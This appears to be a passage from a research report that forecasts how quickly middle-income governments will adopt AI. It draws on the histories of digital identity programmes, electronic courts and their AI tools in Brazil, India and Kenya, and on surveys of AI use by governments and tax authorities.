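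Setya Novanto, later speaker of Indonesia's House of Representatives, took kickbacks in 2011 and 2012 on the project to issue electronic identity cards. A Jakarta court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in April 2018. Chadijah (2018), in *Indonesia*, puts the sum that disappeared at 2.3 trillion rupiah, about $170 million. The president put the project's total cost at about six trillion rupiah.

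The theft also caused delays years later. According to the Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia, the president said that officials at the home affairs ministry had become uneasy at their work because investigators had summoned 32 people, and he blamed the case for late cards and a shortage of blank forms. He had an obvious interest in blaming the scandal, but officials plausibly do sign fewer contracts while colleagues are under investigation. The Supreme Court took nearly 2,000 days to decide Novanto's request for a review, and cut his sentence to 12.5 years in mid-2025 (Rahman, 2025).

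### Two countries in court

Privacy lawsuits affected the speed of rollout very differently in India and Kenya. In India, UIDAI kept enrolling people in Aadhaar through years of legal challenges. The agency had issued almost a billion numbers by the time it gained a statutory basis in March 2016. On 26 September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar law by four judges to one. The court let the government require the number for welfare benefits, but not for bank accounts, phone connections or school examinations. It also ruled that nobody entitled to a benefit should lose it because a fingerprint check had failed.

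The judgment came too late to slow enrolment but probably reduced use. Banks and phone companies had been using e-KYC ("know your customer"), a service that sends them a person's details from the Aadhaar database. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India reported 3.85 billion of these transactions in 2017–18, 2.06 billion in the year of the judgment and 0.89 billion in the year after. UIDAI also started charging ₹20 per transaction in March 2019, so the court was not the only cause. Parliament changed the law in July 2019 to allow voluntary use for bank accounts and SIM cards, and the number of transactions recovered a little.

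Kenyan courts halted two successive digital identity programmes because the government had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people whose data it would hold. The government registered people en masse for the first, Huduma Namba, in 2019, and the High Court ruled against issuing the cards in 2021. The Court of Appeal then refused to let the work continue without an assessment, as The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety* reported, and the programme ended. Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* describes the December 2023 order that halted its successor, Maisha Namba, for the same reason.

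The first halt to Kenya's Maisha Namba lasted until February 2024, by which time 600,000 applications were waiting. A judge ordered a second halt in July 2024 and lifted it the next month, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Approves Maisha Card Rollout in Latest Ruling* (2024). Together the halts delayed the programme by only a few months, whereas the loss of Huduma Namba set the government back about four years because it had to start again in 2023 with a new card.

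In 2026 Kenya was still building its digital identity system. It produced 1.5 million ID cards between January and May (Ibrahim, 2026, *1.5 million ID cards produced as government digitises 42 million records*). As of October, it planned to link hospital birth notifications to Maisha Namba by December (Macdonald, 2026, *Kenya targets December rollout of digital birth registration across SHA hospitals*).

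The countries differed mainly in the law in force when their programmes began. Kenya passed a data protection act in 2019, so opponents of its programme could point to a specific document that the government had failed to produce. India had no such act at the time, so petitioners there had to argue from the constitution, which took much longer. Many more middle-income countries have data protection laws now, so a government that introduces AI today is more likely to face a lawsuit like Kenya's than one like India's.

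### The years between enrolment and use

An identity number changes very little if nobody checks it. In the five stages of adoption, enrolment is a kind of access, and use becomes routine only when offices check the number in ordinary transactions. UIDAI calls each check an authentication. An office sends in the number with a fingerprint, a one-time code or personal details, and the database confirms or rejects the match. The average number of authentications per holder can be calculated from the auditor's figures.

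| Year to March | Numbers issued so far (millions) | Authentications in the year (millions) | Per number issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 312 | 2.4 | 0.01 |
| 2014 | 610 | 65 | 0.1 |
| 2015 | 805 | 340 | 0.4 |
| 2016 | 999 | 1,098 | 1.1 |
| 2017 | 1,133 | 4,036 | 3.6 |
| 2018 | 1,207 | 12,619 | 10.5 |
| 2021 | 1,290 | 14,134 | 11.0 |

In December 2013, about half of India's adults had an Aadhaar number, but only 3.8 million people, fewer than 1% of holders, had ever used one to authenticate. Average use passed one authentication per holder per year in 2015–16 and ten in 2017–18. Routine use, taken as ten authentications a year, therefore came about four years after half of adults had enrolled. Use kept growing long after enrolment had levelled off. According to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026), the chairman of UIDAI put it at around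 100 million authentications a day in September 2026, or about 27 a year per holder.

These averages can mislead because banks and phone companies account for some of the checks, and UIDAI does not record what any check was for, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026). The ministry's count of more than 3,100 benefit schemes that use Aadhaar is firmer evidence about public agencies, although it does not give the share of payments that depend on a check. Checks can also fail. UIDAI told the auditor that only 74–76% of fingerprint transactions succeeded in 2019–20. A later section covers the trials in Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand that measured how biometric checks affected benefit payments.

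The Philippine gap is at least as long. About half the adults had registered by 2021, but the state health insurer did not sign an agreement to connect its systems to the identity database until March 2026, as BusinessWorld's *PSA* (2026) reported. The word "authenticated" can hide such a gap. In the same report, the head of the statistics authority said the authority had "already authenticated 91 million" people, meaning it had checked that each registrant was a unique person. In India the word refers to a transaction, and the national identity system handles more than 91 million of these a day.

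Brazil's gap was much shorter. Serpro (2023) reported that citizens logged in to gov.br 813 million times in the first three months of 2023, two years after the portal reached 100 million accounts. With about 145 million accounts by then, that is between five and six logins per account. The most popular service, with 194 million visits, was the digital work record that Brazilian employees need. Brazilians had a reason to log in from the start because the portal opened with services already attached, whereas UIDAI issued numbers first and other agencies had to find uses for them.

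Security was slower to catch up in Brazil. In 2023, 82 million accounts were still at the lowest level, which allows only low-risk transactions. The highest level, which opens all 4,500 services on the portal, did not overtake the lowest until 2025, with 67.55 million accounts against 67.53 million.

### How far the analogy with AI holds

The practice of central purchasing carries over from digital identity to AI, and so do its risks. In August 2012 UIDAI appointed the Indian company HCL Infosystems to run all its technical operations for seven years, under a contract worth ₹19.8 billion, and in March 2021 the company was still working under an extension. This was tolerable for a fingerprint database, which had to do much the same job in 2021 as in 2012. For a language model, seven years with one supplier would be serious vendor lock-in, so governments will need contracts that let them change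 the model.

The risk of legal challenge also applies to AI, mainly to systems with a role in decisions. Kenya's High Court has temporarily suspended a system of automated traffic fines (Gitonga, *Court suspends NTSA smart driving licence, automated fines system*). Frequent new versions of AI models add to the risk because an impact assessment written for one model may not cover its replacement. A Kenyan agency that did its paperwork properly could therefore be open to challenge again within months.

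The clearest difference between AI and digital identity programmes is that AI needs no enrolment centres, fingerprint scanners or plastic cards, though this shortens the wait less than it seems to. In India, about four and a half years passed between the decision to start the programme and the first identity number, three more until half of adults had one, and another four until use was routine. Without the enrolment drive, India would still have taken about eight or nine years. Brazil, which skipped most of the physical work, took about four. A forecast based on identity programmes alone would therefore put routine use of AI four to nine years after a government decides on it, and later where records are as incomplete as Nigeria's or courts as strict as Kenya's.

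The main reason to doubt that range is that AI changes what officials themselves do. A minister can impose identity checks by decree, because software can refuse to release a payment until the clerk has scanned a finger. No similar control can make a tax inspector read an AI summary with care, or stop the inspector from ignoring it, so routine use could come more slowly than it did for Aadhaar. On the other hand, a clerk gains little personally from scanning fingerprints but may save an hour a day with a drafting assistant, so some will start using AI before anyone tells them to.

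Identity systems also matter for AI directly, because software that acts for citizens needs a way to prove whom it is acting for. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents'*, reports that UIDAI is preparing for people to delegate authentication to AI agents. India can plan for this because thousands of schemes already check Aadhaar numbers. In the Philippines or Kenya, if an agent applied for a benefit today, staff would often still ask to see the person's identity card.

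## Case histories of electronic courts and the AI tools added to them

Courts are a closer precedent for frontier AI than identity programmes are. Judges and clerks spend much of their day reading and writing, which language models can help with. Some courts in middle-income countries have already added AI to their digital files, so forecasters can date both the move away from paper and the arrival of AI tools.

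| Courts | Digitisation begins | Most new case files digital | First AI tool | AI in routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2006 | about 2015 | 2018 | some tools by 2025 |
| India | 2007 | not yet | 2019 | not by August 2026 |
| Kenya (court mediation only) | 2020 | by 2022 | after 2022 | by 2026 |

The entry for routine use in Brazil relies on what the courts reported about their own tools.

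### Nineteen years of eCourts in India

The Indian government launched the eCourts Mission Mode Project in 2007, a year after it approved the identity number that became Aadhaar, but the project's first phase began only in 2011. The table lists the budget approved for each phase and the achievements reported in the Press Information Bureau's *The Digital Transformation of the Indian Judiciary* (2026).

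| Phase | Budget | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| I, 2011–2015 | ₹9.35 billion | Computers and basic networks for over 14,000 courts |
| II, 2015–2023 | ₹16.7 billion | Public database of pending cases, e-filing, help desks, five times as many video links |
| III, 2023–2027 | ₹72.1 billion | So far, e-filing in 4,519 courts and equipment for paperless work in 474 |

The budget for phase III is nearly eight times that of phase I, and the courts have had trouble spending it. The High Courts spent ₹25.1 billion, or 35% of the phase III budget, in the three financial years to March 2026, according to figures the government gave Parliament in July 2026 (Press Information Bureau, 2026). The Pioneer's *Union Budget* reports an allocation of ₹12 billion for 2026–27. If the courts spend all of that, they will have used about half of the budget with only a few months of the phase left. The cabinet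 approved phase III in September 2023, but the Chief Justice did not formally launch it until 11 April 2026, according to Mittal and Shrivastava's *Technology A Constitutional Instrument* (2026).

Low spending could just mean that equipment cost less than planned, but the e-filing figures also suggest slow progress. Phase III has supplied extra hardware to 18,380 courts, about four times as many as have e-filing. Indian courts received just over 12.5 million cases through the e-filing platform between its launch and June 2026. Brazil's courts receive more than three times as many new cases in one year, nearly all of them electronically.

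The government set aside ₹536 million, or 0.7%, of the phase III budget for AI. It approved that budget ten months after ChatGPT launched, so the sum is a poor guide to what the courts would want to spend on AI now.

In August 2026 the Press Information Bureau still listed the courts' AI tools as under pilot testing. They include software that transcribes oral arguments in constitutional cases, a legal research assistant called LegRAA, and voice-to-text and translation tools for judges who dictate their orders. Another tool, built with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, finds defects in electronically filed petitions, and 200 advocates have access to the prototype.

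India's Supreme Court has taken AI translation well beyond a pilot. It began using AI to translate its judgments in 2019, and by March 2025 more than 83,000 translations were available in 18 Indian languages. The court was probably willing to start with translation partly because it helps people read judgments already delivered and cannot change who won.

Chronicle India's *e-Courts Mission Mode Project Phase III* reports that in December 2025 the Indian government told Parliament it had no formal policy on AI in courts. Each High Court carries out the eCourts project in its own region, which the Press Information Bureau presents as a way to meet local needs. High Courts can also write their own AI rules, so judges in one state may face restrictions that judges in another do not. In July 2025, the Kerala High Court barred district judges from using AI to reach findings or decide cases, allowed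 only tools it had approved, and told courts to keep a record of each use.

The Supreme Court of the Philippines started testing an eCourt system in Quezon City in 2013 and extended it to some other cities, but most trial courts went on working mainly on paper. The court's reform plan for 2022 to 2027 included a new eCourt application, so nine years after the pilot began, the judiciary was planning to rebuild its main software. A forecaster who counted the 2013 launch as the arrival of electronic courts would have been wrong by more than a decade for most Philippine judges.

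### Brazil's AI boom

Brazil's Congress passed a law on electronic court proceedings in December 2006. Courts adopted different software, and several case systems are still in use. About half of new cases were electronic by the mid-2010s, and nearly all were by the early 2020s. The National Justice Council (CNJ), which oversees court administration, reports the share of electronic cases in yearbooks such as *Justiça em Números 2024* (2024).

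Brazil's courts have a strong reason to want help with their caseload. They received 40.9 million new cases in 2025, the most since the series began in 2009, and ended the year with 75.5 million pending, according to Correio da Manhã's *Judiciário acumulou 75,5 milhões de ações em 2025* (2026). That is an average of roughly 2,200 new cases and 4,100 pending ones for each of the country's approximately 18,500 judges.

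The Supreme Court started the best-known AI project, Victor, with the University of Brasília in 2018. The court takes certain appeals only if they raise a question that matters beyond the two parties, and Victor sorts incoming appeals by whether they match such a question. Por Dentro de Minas describes the tool as support for a preliminary analysis by the court's staff. The court said that Victor did in about five seconds what took a clerk around 40 minutes. That comparison covers only the sorting step, and an appeal can still wait months for a judge, so the share of time saved on the whole case is much smaller.

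Few other courts followed at first. The CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) lists 157 AI projects in 43 courts, based on the courts' answers in November 2025. Of these, 16 began between 2018 and 2022, 13 in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 67 in 2025. In early 2025, according to Itabira Online, the systems in use mainly searched for and grouped similar cases and classified documents. By November, 82 of the 157 projects used generative AI, and common tasks were summarising documents (69 projects) and drafting text such as orders and judgments (56).

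This count probably exaggerates how sudden the boom was. In an earlier survey, the CNJ's *Pesquisa Inteligência Artificial no Judiciário 2024* (2025), courts reported 111 projects in 2022, 140 in 2023 and 178 in 2024. The 2024 total included 80 projects from earlier years that were still active. A year later, courts listed only 29 projects from before 2024. They may have abandoned the other 50 or so, or just not reported them, since fewer courts listed projects in the later survey. Either way, a list of current projects understates how many began in earlier years. The rise in 2024 and 2025 is so large that correcting for this probably wouldn't eliminate it.

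Courts described 92 of the 157 projects as finished and in regular use, but this is limited evidence of routine use because a tool can be in production while most judges ignore it. Only 32 projects had performance indicators that someone checked regularly, and 48 had no formal indicators. Thirteen had published reports on how well they worked.

Brazil adopted rules on generative AI in its courts when the boom was well under way. The CNJ had issued general rules on AI in 2020. It later dismissed a 2023 challenge to the use of ChatGPT in drafting judicial acts, noting that it already had a working group on the subject. The group began work in November 2023, and the CNJ (2025) voted for new rules on 18 February 2025. According to the newspaper Tribuna de Minas, judges should use their court's official tools, but if the court has none, they may contract their own that meet the CNJ's security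 standards. The rules also forbid courts to use AI to predict crimes from a person's characteristics or to use generative AI in confidential cases.

In its 2025 mapping, the CNJ partly credits the rules for the growth in projects, but 61 of the projects began in 2024, before the council voted on them. Compliance also came later than use. By November 2025, courts considered 56 projects fully compliant and had not yet assessed another 61. Only two projects had an algorithmic impact assessment. Kenyan judges twice halted an identity programme because it lacked a similar document, so Brazil's courts could be vulnerable if litigants began to challenge their tools.

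### Kenya's mediators

Kenya's courts began sending some family disputes to mediators in 2016. The service now operates in 120 court registries across all 47 counties, according to The Star's *Judiciary pushes mediation to ease case backlog in courts* (2026). At the start, staff kept records on paper and in Excel, so nobody could easily see which mediators were free.

In 2020 the judiciary began working with World Bank researchers, who helped it move the records into a single database. The World Bank's *A Justice System's Leap from Records to Results* reports that the share of cases with data problems fell from 73% in 2021 to 2% in 2022. Delays in assigning and paying mediators fell by about 60%. The judiciary achieved this with an ordinary management information system, before it used any machine learning.

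The database also showed that staff had given some qualified mediators many cases and others none, and had assigned some cases to people who were not eligible. The researchers added an algorithm that suggests a mediator for each new case based on caseload limits and past results, and a court officer accepts or rejects the suggestion. The system, Cadaster, can assign a mediator in about a day, compared with up to ten days before. It handles more than 10,000 cases a year and over 1,500 mediators, according to the World Bank.

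It is less clear whether the algorithm gets more disputes settled. In a randomised trial registered as *Mediator Value Added and the Matching of Mediators to Court Cases*, researchers split mediators into two groups by their estimated past performance and assigned new cases to the groups at random. The group with better records closed cases 15% faster, but the two groups reached agreement about equally often. The researchers had estimated that better matching could raise agreement rates by 10–20%, and 58% of the disputes were still returning to court. A second trial, of the full algorithm, was still running when they presented these results.

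Cadaster is the clearest case here of AI in routine use, which it reached within six years of the start of digitisation. However, it handles one well-defined task, and World Bank data scientists worked on it throughout. A court with neither advantage would probably take longer.

### How long AI took to follow the files

Courts in Brazil and India each got their first AI tool 12 years after the decision to digitise. After 19 years, Brazil had dozens of tools in regular use, while India was still running pilots. Part of that time was a wait for better AI, so the two cases don't show that courts need about two decades to go from digitising to regular AI use. Around 2015, when half of Brazil's new cases were electronic, no language model could write a usable summary of a case file, let alone a draft judgment.

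Projects that began after ChatGPT's release are therefore a better guide for a court that already has electronic files. Of the 98 AI projects that Brazilian courts started in 2024, 42 were in production when the CNJ surveyed the courts for that year, and another ten were finished but waiting for authorisation or held up for other reasons. A court with digital files can probably go from an idea to a working tool in one to two years. But of 92 older projects whose status the courts updated, 12 ended in 2024, most of them before they were finished.

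It is harder to say when most judges come to use an official tool in an ordinary week, because courts rarely publish usage figures. Brazil's Supreme Court launched its generative tool, MARIA, in December 2024, and at first limited it to summarising votes and reports and suggesting replies in one type of case. If courts take two or three years to widen such limits, train staff and connect the tool to their case software, routine use would come three to five years after a first generative project. This is a rough estimate, since no court in the table has completed that sequence.

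A court that still works on paper could wait much longer for digital files than for AI. In Brazil, half of new cases were electronic about nine years after its electronic court law. Indian and Philippine courts have taken longer and still not reached half. AI may shorten this stage, because current models can read scanned pages and extract the names, dates and claims that a clerk once had to type. Courts would still need to pay for scanning and persuade lawyers to file electronically.

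### Judges who did not wait

Individual judges adopted AI much faster than their courts did. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, a Colombian judge in Cartagena asked it questions in a case about health costs for an autistic child and included the answers in the judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in Judgment T-323 of 2024. It found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached the decision before consulting the chatbot, but it held that AI cannot replace a judge's own reasoning. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidance. The council did so in December 2024, nearly two years after the Cartagena judgment.

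The best evidence on judges in a middle-income country comes from the CNJ's *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, a survey answered by 1,681 judges and 16,844 staff in May and June 2024. About half of each group had tried generative AI, but only about a sixth had used it at work. Of the judges who had used it, 76.4% relied mainly on free versions, 23.0% on paid ones, and 0.6% (five people) on a tool from their own court.

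The true shares may be lower, because only 9.1% of judges and 6.0% of staff replied, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. The CNJ argues that its sample is not biased because the respondents resemble the whole judiciary in age and gender, but they could do so and still be more enthusiastic about AI.

Much of the generative AI use that courts reported in their operations was unofficial. In the CNJ's 2024 survey of courts, staff used accounts tied to their personal e-mail addresses in 57.6% of cases, and more than half of those accounts were paid versions that staff had bought themselves. Courts bought and distributed licences in 23.9% of cases. The use of personal accounts was only partly shadow AI, since the courts knew about it well enough to report it.

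UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, asked the same question in a survey covering 96 countries, published in 2024. More than 500 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other judicial workers responded, according to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*. Of the respondents, 44% had used AI tools for work. Sources differ slightly on a second figure, 9%. UNDP, the UN's development programme, describes it as the share who had received any training or guidance, while FAIR-PReSONS, a project hosted by the University of the Aegean, describes it as the share whose organisations had issued guidelines or offered training.

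The 44% is a poor estimate of use by judges. The sample was not random, averages five or six people per country, and includes lawyers, who face fewer restrictions than judges do. A much larger survey in Brazil at about the same time found a much lower share using AI at work. The gap between use and guidance is more believable because it appears in Brazil too. In 2024 only 17.8% of responses from Brazilian courts mentioned internal guidelines on generative AI, though in a further 21.2% the courts relied on the council's general rules of 2020.

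Both surveys are also old by the standards of AI, though UNDP was still citing UNESCO's figures in June 2026. AcademicJobs' *A Revolução da IA Generativa no Setor Jurídico Brasileiro* reports a more recent survey by the law school FGV Direito SP of more than 1,800 legal professionals in Brazil, including judges. About 80% used generative AI frequently in 2026, compared with 55% who reported regular use in 2025. Lawyers face more competition than judges do, so the figure for judges alone could be well below 80%. Still, use by judges has very likely grown a good deal since 2024.

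In December 2025 UNESCO issued AI guidelines for courts that set out 15 principles, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. UNDP counts at least ten Asia-Pacific jurisdictions whose courts have issued AI rules or taken formal steps towards them.

Individual judges moved first because using a chatbot let them avoid the delays of procurement and the work of building a tool. In the 2025 mapping, Brazilian courts named technical limits as an obstacle for 60 projects, poor data for 60, a shortage of specialists for 49 and integration with existing software for 43.

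Judges also have unusual control over how they work. A tax inspector's manager can prescribe wording, but judicial independence makes it hard for anyone to tell a judge how to prepare a judgment. It also makes it hard to require judges to use an official tool, so a court that buys a system for every judge may still have to persuade each one to use it.

The official tools were probably also less useful than the commercial ones. They tended to do one task, such as sorting appeals, while a chatbot could summarise, translate, edit and answer questions. Among Brazilian judges who used generative AI in 2024, 58% of those with paid versions used it frequently or always, compared with 11% of those on free versions. The better product explains only part of this difference, because keen users are more likely to pay. Even so, if a court offers its judges a weaker tool than the chatbots on their phones,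 many will probably keep using the chatbots, and banning outside tools would mostly make that use harder to detect.

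## Surveys and official returns on governments' present use of AI

Few governments publish a list of the AI systems they run. According to *Digital Government Outlook 2026*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, only six of 36 member countries had an open register of government algorithms. Estimates of current use therefore rely on surveys, and the results vary widely. In one 2026 survey, a third of digital agencies in lower-middle-income countries had organisation-wide generative AI licences. In another that year, more than 70% of public servants used AI. Both results could be right, because the first measures what the state has paid for, while the second measures officials' use of any AI tool.

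### Digital agencies answering for whole governments

The World Bank sent its AI and Data for Better Governance Survey to 129 economies, and 57 answered the core questions in 2026. Of these, 28 were middle-income (12 lower-middle-income and 16 upper-middle-income), 12 were low-income and 17 were high-income. The Bank's licence figures come from *How Is Government Using Artificial Intelligence?*, a background paper that Timothy Lundy and five colleagues wrote for the Bank.

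The survey asked whether the government gave civil servants licences or other official access to generative AI tools. Only 33% of the lower-middle-income respondents, and none of the low-income ones, had enterprise licences, which cover an organisation rather than a few individuals. An enterprise licence is evidence that a government has reached the access and contract stages, but not that civil servants routinely use the tools.

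The 33% of lower-middle-income respondents with enterprise licences is four countries out of 12. Even if the World Bank had picked those 12 at random, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 61%. More than half of the governments that received the questionnaire never answered it. A government with a well-staffed digital agency is more likely to reply, and probably more likely to have bought licences, so the 33% is more likely to be too high than too low. If none of the other 35 lower-middle-income economies had enterprise licences, the true share would be under 9%.

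Only 17% of low- and lower-middle-income governments had formal guidelines on how civil servants should use generative AI, while 48% were drafting them and 35% had neither guidelines nor a draft. Among upper-middle-income and high-income governments together, 54% had formal guidelines. High-income countries probably raise that figure, so it is hard to apply to upper-middle-income countries alone.

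Respondents to the survey also rated 11 possible obstacles to governments' internal use of AI, from "not a barrier" to "major". Data quality and availability ranked as the biggest obstacle, and a lack of people who could design AI systems was also near the top. Resistance to change, which the questionnaire combined with difficulty in getting support from stakeholders, ranked in the bottom half.

That ranking is weak evidence that officials will welcome AI. Many of these governments had not yet given staff an official tool, and people rarely resist a system they have not had to use. The respondents also worked mostly in digital agencies, whose job is to promote new technology. A union, or a clerk whose work is about to change, might rank the obstacles differently. Limited political interest also ranked low, perhaps because an agency head would find it awkward to tell the World Bank that the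 minister has no interest in AI.

For services that deal directly with citizens, more than 75% of the low- and lower-middle-income respondents said AI's weak performance in local languages was an important obstacle. India has tried to solve this problem centrally through its BHASHINI programme, which offers open access to more than 350 models for speech recognition, translation and text-to-speech in 22 languages. A country with less money, or whose languages have few speakers, may have to wait for foreign companies to cover them. Among these obstacles, trust ranked much lower than skills, and respondents were least worried that frontline workers would distrust AI tools.

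It is also unclear which institutions each response covers. *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) records 65 responses from 58 countries as of 17 June 2026, so some countries sent more than one. A digital agency may know what it has bought for its own staff and a few ministries, but it is much less likely to know what a provincial hospital or the customs service is using. The results can therefore overstate or understate AI use, since an agency might report its own licences as the government's or overlook a system that the tax authority bought itself.

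### Tax authorities since 2018

The only good time series on governments' use of AI covers tax authorities. It comes from the International Survey on Revenue Administration (ISORA), a joint project of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the OECD, the Asian Development Bank and two associations of tax administrations. Each authority answers for itself, so no agency has to report for a whole state. The World Bank used ISORA data to chart the share of authorities that used AI and the share that used chatbots, by income group. The two shares were close, so the table gives one rounded figure for both.

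| Country group | Tax authorities | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 52 | about 30% | about 45% | about 60% |
| Upper-middle income | 43 | about 10% | about 20% | about 35% |
| Lower-middle and low income | 41 | about 10% | about 15% | just under 30% |

Between 2020 and 2023, the share of authorities using AI rose by about 15 percentage points in both upper-middle-income and high-income countries. The upper-middle-income share nearly doubled, but the gap between the two groups stayed at about 25 points. Upper-middle-income authorities in 2023 were roughly where high-income ones had been in 2018 or 2019, a lag of four to five years.

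A little over 40% of revenue agencies worldwide used AI by 2023, and about the same share had virtual assistants, when each income group in the World Bank's chart is weighted by its number of authorities. The Bank's text misleadingly gives worldwide shares of 62% and 56%. The 62% is the highest value in the chart and applies to high-income countries. A forecaster who used that figure as the starting point for middle-income countries would overstate their adoption by more than 20 percentage points.

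The OECD reports an even higher share for a richer set of countries. Its 2025 edition of *Tax Administration* covers 58 jurisdictions, and 69% of their tax administrations used AI by 2023, according to VATupdate's *OECD Report Tax Administration 2025* (2025). *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations* (Stenbøg, 2026) separates administrations that had implemented AI from those still implementing it. Together, they make up around nine in ten. An administration still implementing AI might only have signed a contract or started a pilot, so a survey that merged the two groups would make adoption look much more advanced than it was.

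Nearly all of the AI in this series is older than the kind this report forecasts. Few tax authorities could have bought and installed a generative system between ChatGPT's launch and the end of 2023. Most of the chatbots probably worked from scripted answers, and most of the other systems probably scored returns for audit. The series is useful because the older systems needed approval from the same procurement offices and lawyers. But those systems were less capable, so the series may overstate how long governments will take to adopt language models.

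The word "AI" also covers very different things. *Harnessing AI and Data for Tax Administration* (2026), a guide from the International Growth Centre, gives examples ranging from chatbots based on language models to random forests, a statistical method that can pick out firms likely to be committing fraud. *Digital Tax Administration and the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a presentation by the IMF economist Aslett, uses an aircraft's autopilot to show how hard AI is to define. Most autopilots follow fixed rules, so they count as AI under classical definitions but might not under current ones.

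South Africa's automatic tax assessments are also hard to classify. The World Bank gives them as an example of AI in tax administration, but ordinary matching rules could do much of the work of filling in returns from employers' and banks' records. The system completed 5.8 million assessments in 2025 and paid out more than $580 million in refunds within 72 hours. If the assessments count as AI, South Africa has reached the last of the five stages, a role in decisions, for millions of people; otherwise, the figures show only that its tax authority has excellent digital records.

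Tight budgets limit how much poorer authorities can do with any of these systems. Aslett reports that in 2023 the median share of operating costs that tax administrations spent on information and communications technology was 12.4% in advanced economies and 4.3% in emerging and developing ones, down from 5.4% two years earlier. Latin America and the Caribbean was at 6.4% and sub-Saharan Africa at 3.6%. The figures leave out systems that other parts of government provide, so some authorities have more technology than their spending suggests. But a third of upper-middle-income authorities report using AI, and on budgets like these, a good deal of it may be running in small units.

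The ISORA returns also come out slowly. *ISORA 2023 Tax Administration* (Crandall, Gavin and colleagues, 2026), published by the IMF, describes a round that covered 166 tax administrations and the 2022 fiscal year. If later rounds also take about four years to publish, the first returns to cover tax authorities' use of generative AI in 2026 may not be available until about 2030.

### The OECD's members and candidates

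The OECD survey covers the whole of central government. Of the 36 OECD members that took part, 35 used AI in at least one of four areas: internal processes, public services, policymaking and oversight. The share using it for internal processes rose from 70% in the 2023 edition to 86% in the 2025 edition, an increase of eight countries. Three members that took part in 2025 had no data for 2023 and could account for up to three of the eight, so at least five governments that had previously reported no such use must have started.

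The figures in the 2025 edition describe 2023 and 2024. A government counts as a user of AI for internal processes if a single ministry classifies documents with it, so 97% of governments could qualify even if most officials had never seen an AI tool at work. The OECD itself describes a "proliferation of pilots with little potential to scale".

The countries that have applied to join the OECD are more relevant to this forecast. They include upper-middle-income countries such as Brazil, Peru, Indonesia and Thailand, along with richer European ones such as Croatia. Their use of AI was much lower than the members' in every area:

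| Area of government | OECD members | Candidate countries |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 86% | 25% |
| Public services | 75% | 38% |
| Policymaking | 36% | 0% |
| Oversight and accountability | 33% | 17% |

The percentages for candidate countries are based on very few governments. Shares of 25% and 38% are consistent with two and three countries out of eight, and 17% is one out of six. One more country would have raised the figure for internal processes by 12.5 points. The data for Indonesia and Thailand end in 2023, a year earlier than the data for the others.

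Three of the six candidates with full data reported no AI in any of the four areas. It would be surprising if no office in any of those three governments used a fraud model or a chatbot in 2024, so some of these answers probably reflect only what the responding unit knew. A survey that counts countries also gives a small trial the same weight as a system with large effects, such as Brazil's Alice, which checks public purchases for signs of fraud, errors and waste. In 2023 Alice analysed nearly 191,000 acquisitions and triggered 203 audits, involving contracts worth €4.15 billion. It also cut the time to process an audit from 400 days to eight.

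Members and candidates differed less in their use of generative AI. The OECD found that 64% of members and 50% of candidates used it for at least one purpose. Among members, the most common purpose was to support public servants, for example with drafting and search. No member or candidate banned it from government altogether, though some restricted particular products. The narrower gap fits the general pattern of quick access to generative AI, but there were so few candidates that one or two answers could have produced it.

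Among the OECD's poorer members, the survey shows more about preparation for AI than about its use. Mexico had neither a strategy for AI in government nor a funding scheme for it in 2023 and 2024. Colombia has since started a free 80-hour online diploma in AI, which it intends to offer to thousands of officials. Türkiye's research council spent about €4 million over three years on 41 AI projects that paired public institutions with technology firms or research bodies, or roughly €100,000 per project. Denmark put about €26 million into 40 projects, or roughly €650,000 each. Wages are lower in Türkiye, but software licences and computing power cost much the same everywhere.

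None of the candidate countries gave agencies central support for buying AI, such as guidance or standard contract clauses, compared with 58% of members. An agency in a candidate country that wanted to buy a chatbot would have to rely on its own procurement staff to work out what to ask of the supplier.

Only 28% of OECD members had measured any effect of an AI system in government, although half said that evidence of possible savings influenced their decisions to adopt AI. Middle-income governments with smaller budgets for evaluation are unlikely to do better, which may slow the later stages of adoption. A finance ministry can fund a pilot based on a supplier's promise, but it will probably want some results before paying to extend the system to every office in the country.

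### What officials say they do

The Center for Data Innovation's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index* (2026) is based on a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, three of them middle-income (Brazil, India and South Africa). Castro (2026) reported in *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* that over 70% of respondents used AI, but only 18% thought their governments used it effectively.

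The index covers only ten countries, seven of them rich, despite the word "worldwide" in Castro's title. Its 3,335 respondents average about 330 per country, enough for a rough national estimate if the respondents were representative. But, as in the survey of Brazilian judges, keen users were probably more likely to reply. Google, which sells AI tools to governments, sponsored the index. The 70% may still be right, but Google has a commercial interest in ministers believing that their staff already use AI and lack only official support.

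Teachers are among the largest groups of public employees in most countries, and the World Bank's *From predictions to practice* (2026) reports that more than half of them in many middle-income countries say they already use AI. It also found that people in information technology jobs adopted generative AI first and other occupations followed gradually, a process it describes as only beginning in middle-income countries. If ministries follow this pattern, their software teams will use AI routinely well before the officials who process benefit claims do. Teachers may be an exception because they plan lessons alone, often at home, and nobody has to approve the tool.

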